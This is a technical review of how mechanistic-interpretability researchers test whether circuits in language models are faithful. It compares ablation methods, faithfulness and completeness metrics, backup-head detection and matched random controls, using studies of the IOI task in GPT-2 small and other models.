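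They replaced the outputs with averages over ABC prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts contain three different names, so neither of the first two is the obvious answer. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. Wang and colleagues also averaged each sentence template separately, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every prompt being averaged.

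The circuit had an average logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

Wang and colleagues ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLPs intact. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore shows that the 26 heads are mostly sufficient when the MLPs are intact.

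Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the larger circuit. The smaller circuit thus scored better on the keep test, even though it omitted more of the heads they had found to affect the output.

To detect such omissions, they added a criterion called completeness. The circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the experimenter ablates the same set of circuit heads, K, from both. With F as the average logit difference, C as the circuit and M as the model, the gap is

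|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and it should be small for every possible K. The gap was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the strictest version of the criterion.

### Faithfulness and completeness as single numbers

Current work often uses a simpler pair of scores. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them as

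faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit difference, C̄ is the complement running with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness is the result of a keep test. Completeness is the result of a remove test, and despite the name, a lower value is better.

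Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone has 3.3, the complement alone has 0.85, and the fully ablated model has 0.5. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Subtracting m(∅) excludes performance that the fully ablated model already has from a circuit's faithfulness. If the fully ablated model had a logit difference of 3, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.3/1 = 0.3, although it would recover 82.5% of the logit difference by the simple ratio in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

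The new completeness score is a special case of the old criterion, where K is the entire circuit. Removing K from the circuit leaves ∅ and removing it from the model leaves C̄, so the gap is |m(∅) − m(C̄)|, which is the size of the numerator in the formula. Because the new score tests only this one K, it would miss the failures that Wang and colleagues found by searching. For concepts, "completeness" means nearly the opposite, namely how much the concepts recover by themselves.

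The formula works only if ∅ uses the same ablation as C but with an empty circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the formula to test sets of neurons for arithmetic. For ∅, it ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, but for C it ablates only the later MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves the attention heads and early MLPs intact. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, because the intact parts can contribute to performance in C but not in ∅.

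### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a component outputs 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1, depending on the input. The constant 5 might mean "the next word is a name", and the signal might indicate which name. When the signal is +1, the component outputs 6.

| Replacement | Output | Constant part | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | Removed |
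| Resample | 4 or 6 | 5 | Taken from another input |

If a later component subtracts 5 and uses the remainder as the signal, it gets −5 after zero ablation, which is five times as strong as any normal signal and has the wrong sign for this input. After mean ablation it gets 0, which favours neither name. After resampling it gets the other input's signal, either +1 or −1. If that matches the original signal, nothing changes. Otherwise, the model moves towards the other input's answer.

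This happened with a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated all of Pythia 2.8B, a language model. With mean ablation, the model named the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance level. With resampling, it was never right, because the activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport.

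Mean ablation can give later components a value they never normally receive. The example component outputs only 4 or 6, but its mean is 5. A later component that computes (output − 5)² normally gets 1 on every input, but gets 0 after mean ablation. This can change the model's behavior even though the later component never used the signal. Resampling avoids the problem because (4 − 5)² and (6 − 5)² are both 1.

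### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage. They choose the constant a* that minimises

average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In the example with the squared value, a* is either 4 or 6. Both leave the output unchanged, correctly showing that the later component doesn't need the signal.

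Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information the component normally supplies about the input. Spoofing inserts false or incoherent information, such as the signal of −5 after zero ablation. Replacing the component's output with any constant deletes all of its information about the input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

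On the IOI task, they measured the damage from ablating individual heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from random IOI prompts. By this measure, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments comes from spoofing.

The 2022 circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which researchers built by hand from an understanding of the model, also looked much closer to the best available under optimal ablation than under the other ablations Li and Janson compared. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that their search found had 29% less error than the 2022 circuit. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less error.

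Li and Janson regard this as evidence for their method, since a circuit based on careful analysis should contain the important components. But low error is not independent evidence, because they choose the constants to minimise it. Although the constants carry no information about the individual prompt, they can carry some about the task. If every prompt requires a name, a constant that makes names more likely helps any circuit. An optimal-ablation score measures how well the circuit works with the most helpful fixed background that training could find.

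The method also requires more work than taking an average, because the experimenter has to train the constants. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so every circuit needs its own. This makes the method impractical for searches that evaluate thousands of candidate circuits one at a time. Li and Janson's search avoids training constants separately for each candidate by training them and selecting the edges together.

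### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary keep test leaves the circuit's components unchanged, so it can't check researchers' claims about what those components do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis about a model as a claim about which activations an experimenter can swap without changing the model's behaviour.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one component only detects whether a number is even. The experimenter replaces the component's activation on the number 4 with its activation on 18. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement activation can come from any input.

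Causal scrubbing therefore requires an interpretation of every component in the circuit, while a keep test requires only a list of the components. Causal scrubbing also treats each path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes causal scrubbing impractical.

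### Six choices and one circuit

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test by six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, the mean, or another input's value |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit doesn't specify |
| Direction | Damage a run on a normal prompt, or restore a run on a corrupted one |
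| Set | The circuit or its complement |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied some of these choices for the IOI circuit while keeping its heads and connections the same.

Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes particular connections between heads, but its keep test ablated only nodes. If head A in a circuit is connected to the output only through head B, a node test still lets A affect the output directly, because it leaves both heads running. An edge test blocks this direct path because it isn't part of the circuit.

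Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Scores also fell when the researchers ignored the circuit's token positions and ablated everything outside the circuit at every position.

The version closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges and respects the token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favour of the correct name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model. A circuit that recovers 150% of the logit difference is as far from the model's behaviour as one that recovers 50%. The excess suggests that some of the ablated edges normally reduce the logit difference, and so the circuit is missing part of how the model produces its output.

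The original test averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template, and scores also rose steadily when Miller and colleagues used more. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them, so mean ablation with very little data partly resembles resampling.

The results weren't specific to this circuit. When the researchers ablated edges, a circuit for completing a Python function's documentation did significantly better under mean ablation than under resampling. It did much worse when restricted to the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that the model also performs part of the task at other positions.

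### What an average score hides

The IOI scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores get this high when the full model's logit for the correct name is barely higher than its logit for the other name. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

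These prompts make the order of averaging matter. For example, the full model might have a logit difference of 4 on one prompt, where the circuit has 3, and 0.5 on another, where the circuit has 1.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the mean for the circuit by the mean for the model gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference, while the mean of ratios counts every prompt equally, including those with tiny denominators.

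Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the mean of ratios. The ratio of means is more stable, but its score can look good when errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, 89% seems close to a match, although the circuit is too weak on one prompt and twice as strong as the model on the other. Reporting the spread along with the average would reveal these errors.

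Some of the scores varied because of the order of the names. They were consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the edges. Even a circuit found on prompts with the repeated name second did worse on that order (faithfulness −0.12) than on the other (0.20), a difference that an average over both orders would hide.

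### A compiled model with a known algorithm

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 in advance, so Miller and colleagues also studied models made with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

An edge in the model runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer. It carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

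Resampling from the input z, w, w, y, x changes the characters on this edge but leaves the positions as 1 to 5. The head doesn't use the characters, so the output stays the same, and by this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation also removes the positions, which the head needs, so by that test the edge is part of the circuit.

This difference had distorted an earlier evaluation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three automatic methods on X-Proportion and another compiled model. It defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the methods searched with resampling or an approximation of it. None fully recovered the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two methods to rank edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit perfectly in both models.

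### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name once it is clear that a name comes next.

X-Proportion supports this conclusion well. The model needs information about the positions, but researchers can reasonably count that information as part of either the task or the background. Neither circuit is wrong, and researchers could not choose between them by measuring more accurately.

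For mean ablation, however, the choice of dataset matters as much as using a mean. Averaging over ABC prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, while averaging over ordinary web text mostly removes it, because most words in that text are not names. Researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name can therefore use a broader average instead of zero. The broader average also reduces the risk of extreme values, such as the signal of −5, which can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

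Many of the differences that Miller and colleagues measured can't come from a change of task. Means and resampled values from the same ABC prompts preserve the same constant information, yet they gave different scores. The order of averaging changes the score without changing anything in the model. Miller and colleagues also say that a circuit defined by edges needs an edge test, so the choice between nodes and edges isn't open.

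The circuit can be much smaller when the test copies selected heads' outputs into another run instead of ablating everything else. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) copies these outputs from one IOI prompt into a run on another, and counts a success if the model then prefers the first prompt's answer. It tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Three heads were enough for a 90% success rate, while the best pair reached 47% and the best single head 7%.

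These three heads don't replace the circuit of 26, because they only have to supply the information that differs between the prompts while the rest of the model runs normally on the second prompt. In the original keep test, the circuit had to work with all the other heads frozen at their averages.

### Ablation in current research

Researchers still haven't agreed on one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation by default, although it calls zero an arbitrary value. It repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) replaces heads with their averages over 500 examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the edges outside the circuit.

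Arora and colleagues use mean ablation to test circuits for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. When they build circuits from SAE features instead, they include the SAE's error term if its attribution is high enough, so they don't have to decide in advance whether to retain it.

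Resampling doesn't always give a lower score than mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that fewer edges carry a given behaviour, uses resampling from a corrupted prompt throughout. When it used mean ablation to retest some of its circuits for completing Python documentation, circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92. A circuit found with one kind of replacement may depend on the background that replacement leaves in place, so it can score higher when tested with the same kind.

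*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 combinations of seven discovery objectives, seven ablations, four metrics and several other settings for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The claims about the circuit had a flip rate of 73%, or 57% when they didn't include the circuit's size. Because the other settings varied too, these figures don't show how much of the instability comes from the ablation alone. One objective failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations, and in 52% of those no circuit met the required threshold.

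A more faithful circuit can also do worse on new prompts than a less faithful one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and finds pairs in which this happens. In one group of such pairs, tested with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit's performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make the most detailed recent case for mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when all other nodes were frozen at their averages over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than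 those in an ordinary model that predicted its training data equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues prefer means to resampling from a paired prompt because means gave them more complete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable contains a set or a string. Paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in what the variable contains. To answer correctly, the model copies the variable's name to another position and later uses it to look up the type. Resampling from the paired prompt leaves the name unchanged, so the components that copy it appear unnecessary. Averaging over the training data removes the name, which shows that the model needs those components. The same problem with resampling occurs in X-Proportion, where it preserves the positions.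 In early experiments, they found that resampling made good scores much easier to get but led to less satisfactory circuits.

They acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which would require the circuit to work with any values that the irrelevant nodes take on the training data. In early tests, their circuits had much more trouble with even this part of causal scrubbing. They also accept that a mean can produce unfamiliar activations, but argue that these should hurt performance far more often than they help, which would make circuits look worse. The IOI scores above 100% show that ablating everything outside a circuit can also help it, so this argument is plausible but not certain.

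In their keep test, Gao and colleagues removed the other nodes and then adjusted the scale and offset of the final logits, because the reduced models were often over- or underconfident. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. A circuit can therefore pass the test after a correction that the original model didn't need. They also ran a remove test, in which they ablated only the circuit, and performance on the tasks dropped severely.

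## Ablating the circuit itself: backups and matched controls

In a remove test, the damage from ablating a circuit can be misleadingly small, because other components may compensate for its loss. It can also be misleadingly large, because ablating many components harms performance on almost any task, even if they have no special role in it.

### How backup heads take over

In the IOI task, GPT-2 small relies on three name mover heads to copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution to the logit difference from the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a response researchers call self-repair.

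A circuit that includes the name movers but not their backups can therefore pass the keep test and fail the remove test. In the keep test, the experimenter ablates the backups along with everything else outside the circuit, and the circuit still performs the task. In the remove test, the backups keep running and compensate for the loss of the name movers. The max model gives the same result, but both of its features are active from the start, whereas a backup head may do little until the name movers are ablated.

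To test whether the backups' stronger response helped preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the backups is a more specific test than ablating them, because it keeps their normal contribution and blocks only their response to the name movers' ablation.

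### Six heads with 100% sufficiency

Master's thesis work on the same model and task shows that it can be hard to attribute a failed remove test to backups. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) selected six heads by copying activations from normal prompts into runs on prompts with the names swapped. On 50 prompts, the heads had 100% sufficiency but only 22% comprehensiveness, meaning that ablating them removed about a fifth of the logit difference. Mahale concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, because the model has backup mechanisms.

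Mahale, however, calculates the sufficiency score by adding up the heads' separate contributions and dividing by the normal logit difference. This isn't a keep test, because the model is never run on those heads alone. The paper also reports that the six heads account for 61.4% of the logit difference, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 100%. The two figures may use different scales. The logit difference was 3.36 on normal prompts and −3.53 on swapped ones, a gap of 6.89. If the heads recover 61.4% of that gap, they contribute 4.23, which is more than 3.36, so a score capped at 100% would reach its maximum.

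The comparison with random heads is a bigger problem for the backup explanation.

| Heads ablated | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected by patching | 100% | 22.0% |
| Six selected by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| Six selected at random | 46.7% | 28.8% |

Ablating random heads did slightly more damage than ablating the six selected heads. Backups could explain why removing important heads does little damage, but not why removing random heads does more. The selection also included two heads that Mahale classifies as backups, so the ablation disabled some of the expected compensation. The difference may be noise, given 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points for the selected heads, but the result is not evidence that these heads are especially necessary.

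### Finding backups by ablating twice

Ablating heads one at a time can miss a backup completely. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small model in which the output is

score = q + (1 − q) · b,

where q is 1 if the name movers are running and 0 if they are ablated, and b is the same for the backup.

| Ablated | q | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Name movers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
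| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the backup alone has no effect, just like ablating an irrelevant head. Gradients don't distinguish the two heads either, because b is multiplied by 1 − q, which is 0 in the intact model. The backup's importance becomes visible only after the name movers are ablated.

Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, therefore measures every head twice. The experimenter supplies a set S of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and treats the other 141 heads as candidates. The procedure has five steps:

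1. Run the intact model and record its logits at the position where the name should appear.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore the candidates, ablate all of S together, and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Subtract the effect in step 2 from the effect in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

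In symbols, the score of candidate u is

E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z₀ − z_u),

where z₀ is the intact model's logits and each subscript names the ablated heads. E measures the size of a change as the variance of the individual logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, which is appropriate because it leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

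The subtraction separates backups from heads that were already important. A head whose effect is 2 both before and after S is removed scores 0, while a head whose effect rises from 0.1 to 2 scores 1.9.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking put the eight documented backups near the top. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

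| Ablation | Each head alone | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

CoAx did better with every replacement value. Under zero ablation, ranking heads only by their effect after removing S gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. The procedure takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run, compared with 141 for ablating each head alone.

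Despite the high AUC, the top of CoAx's list also includes heads that aren't known backups. Under zero ablation, four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads and six were among the top twenty. Freezing CoAx's top eight after ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. Some of the other heads therefore probably take part in the repair, and the list of documented backups may be incomplete.

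Adding CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed. The difference between the circuit's response and the full model's fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads gave a difference of 0.50. This comparison applies Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, with the name movers as the ablated set K.

The change in each head's direct contribution to the logit difference identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.971, slightly better than CoAx. This measure has an advantage in the comparison because it closely resembles the one researchers originally used to identify the backups. It also requires the correct and incorrect answers, which CoAx doesn't.

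The evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, CoAx scores were positively correlated with the damage from freezing each head in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads CoAx selected for a repetition task worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than a stronger baseline, adding the next heads with the same known role.

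The most convincing check is a matched control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to task performance and effect on the output. With these sets as S, the backups had an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any disturbance of similar size.

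### A necessity score with a matched control

Large circuits need such a control even more, because removing many components reduces the model's capacity for everything. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their necessity score:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control set is a random selection of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Suppose a model is 90% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 20% without the circuit and to 65% without the control set. Necessity is then (65 − 20)/90 = 0.5. The raw drop of 70 points overstates the circuit's importance, because removing the control set also lowers accuracy by 25 points.

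They studied five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and another 200 to test them.

For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attributions. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the units, and with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use signals passed backwards through the model to estimate the effect of patching.

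To measure consistency, they calculated reuse, the average share of one example's selected components that also belong to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for circuits of components but only 3.9% for circuits of neurons. With RelP, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%. So different additions use mostly the same heads and MLP blocks, but few of the same neurons.

High reuse could mean that the circuit contains the mechanism for addition, or that it contains parts the model needs for every task. To tell these apart, Li and Subramani also measured a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus its average loss when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. If addition loses 70 points without its own circuit and an average of 69 points without each of the others, the gap is 1 point.

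The table gives averages over models and tasks. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over corrupted prompts for the task being tested.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
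| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

For circuits of components, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The result barely changed under mean ablation, so it doesn't depend on setting activations to zero. The larger RelP gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points under zero ablation, compared with between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three models.

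The circuits of different tasks also overlap heavily. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so the selected components depended more on the attribution method than on the task.

MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of 26 blocks must share at least 22, and ablating either one leaves the model with almost no MLPs. Both ablations could then reduce task performance so much that there is no measurable difference between them.

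This also weakens the control, because only about two MLP blocks are left outside the addition circuit and no control set can match its 24. The control must be smaller or contain attention heads instead, so part of the high necessity of EAP-IG circuits may come from ablating far more MLP blocks than are ablated in the control. The neuron circuits don't have this problem because each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to draw from.

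Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit didn't share with another's, using a stricter version of the circuits. For most tasks, ablating these components damaged other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Addition was the exception. Ablating its unshared components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some components can therefore be specific to a task even if its circuit as a whole isn't.

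The neuron circuits were more specific, except on IOI, where ablating them left accuracy unchanged. A circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves out attention heads, which perform most of the known computation in that task. Because few neurons are reused, a specific circuit also covers only a small part of what the model uses on any one example, which limits what the circuit can explain.

In a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B that retained the SAE's error term, Li and Subramani found little sign that SAE features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with 91% to 100% for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature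 circuits had one advantage: they were about a tenth of the size.

The IOI results again differed. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own highest-scoring features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example, so a single fixed circuit would miss them.

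### Unimportant heads that pass the keep test

A control set can also show that a keep test is misleading. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, then tested them on Indonesian and four related languages. They compared each circuit with an equal number of heads whose attributions were close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits averaged 52.5 of the model's 672 heads.

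The table shows the results for that model, averaged over the five languages. The keep score is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains, and the remove score is the share lost.

| Heads | Keep, zero ablation | Remove, zero ablation | Keep, mean ablation | Remove, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 63.95% | 16.04% | 90.9% | 29.9% |
| Near-zero attribution | 69.90% | 5.59% | 62.1% | 5.8% |

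Under zero ablation, the supposedly unimportant heads scored higher on the keep test than the circuit did, although removing them did much less harm than removing the circuit. In the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, the circuit did better on both tests. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that a high keep score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the answer. They consider the remove test more informative here.

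The reversal in the average depends on one language, Buginese, for which the near-zero heads kept 93.35% of the accuracy and the circuit kept 59.45%. Without Buginese, the circuit kept an average of 65.1% and the near-zero heads 64.0%. On Indonesian, where the researchers found the circuit, the circuit kept 57.4% and the near-zero heads 46.5%.

The scoring formula may also make the keep test too easy. The task has three labels, so a model that always gives the same answer can be right about a third of the time. If the full model is right only 45% of the time, the constant answer keeps 33.3/45 = 74% of the full model's accuracy without using the text. Arora and colleagues' definition of faithfulness avoids this by subtracting the performance of the fully ablated model.

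The circuit had a clear lead under mean ablation, but the researchers had also used mean-ablation scores to choose which heads to keep in it. Its lead under zero ablation in the remove test is therefore more independent evidence that its heads matter.

### Circuits that beat every random set

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a stronger result against random controls. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They found separate circuits for four groups of tokens, from rare to common, and for a mixture of all four, repeating each search three times.

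Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

Random edge sets are a weak baseline because they rarely form a working path through the model. The researchers drew edges from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits contained about 2.8% of the edges, so a random set of that size would contain a given chain of three edges with a probability of about 0.028³, or 1 in 46,000. The model has many possible chains, but a useful one needs all its edges. A circuit can therefore outperform random sets simply because it connects the input to the output.

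Comparing a circuit with random sets also can't show whether the circuit is specific to the condition in which the researchers found it. In this study, the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but worked largely interchangeably. The researchers took the edges found for only one group of tokens and added them to the core shared by all groups. Depending on the model, the average improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on the edges' own group.

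The researchers tested the comparison between groups with a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The group comparison detected the difference in those models, so it would probably also have detected a similarly large difference between rare and common tokens, though it could miss smaller ones.

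The random comparison tests whether a circuit performs better than arbitrary edges, while Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares it with circuits for other tasks. The Pythia circuits could outperform every random set and still consist mostly of edges that the model uses for many tasks. To test that, the researchers would have to remove each circuit and measure how much performance drops on tasks other than copying.

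### Turning a comparison into a hypothesis test

Such comparisons can be made into formal statistical tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed tests for whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal (free of unneeded parts). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites their work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

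A simple test of this kind starts from the null hypothesis that the circuit is no better than a random draw from some reference group. The experimenter draws n sets from that group, scores them in the same way as the circuit, and calculates

p = (1 + number of sets that score at least as well) / (n + 1).

If a circuit beats all 100 random edge sets, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the circuit is an arbitrary selection of edges. Drawing more random sets could lower p further but would provide no evidence about other tasks, because the null hypothesis would stay the same.

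The reference group therefore determines what the test can show.

| Reference group | What a low p-value would support |
|---|---|
| Random edges | The circuit is better than an arbitrary selection |
| Connected sets of edges | Its advantage isn't only that it connects input to output |
| Sets matched in size, component type and depth | Its advantage isn't only due to those properties |
| Circuits for other tasks | It matters more for this task than those circuits do |

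The necessity score is the damage from ablating a set, so a higher score is better for the circuit. A specificity test uses the same score to compare the circuit with other tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani have only five such circuits for each task and model, so even if a task's own circuit did more damage than all five, p would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would require circuits for at least 19 other tasks, and those tasks would have to be a reasonable sample of what the model can do.
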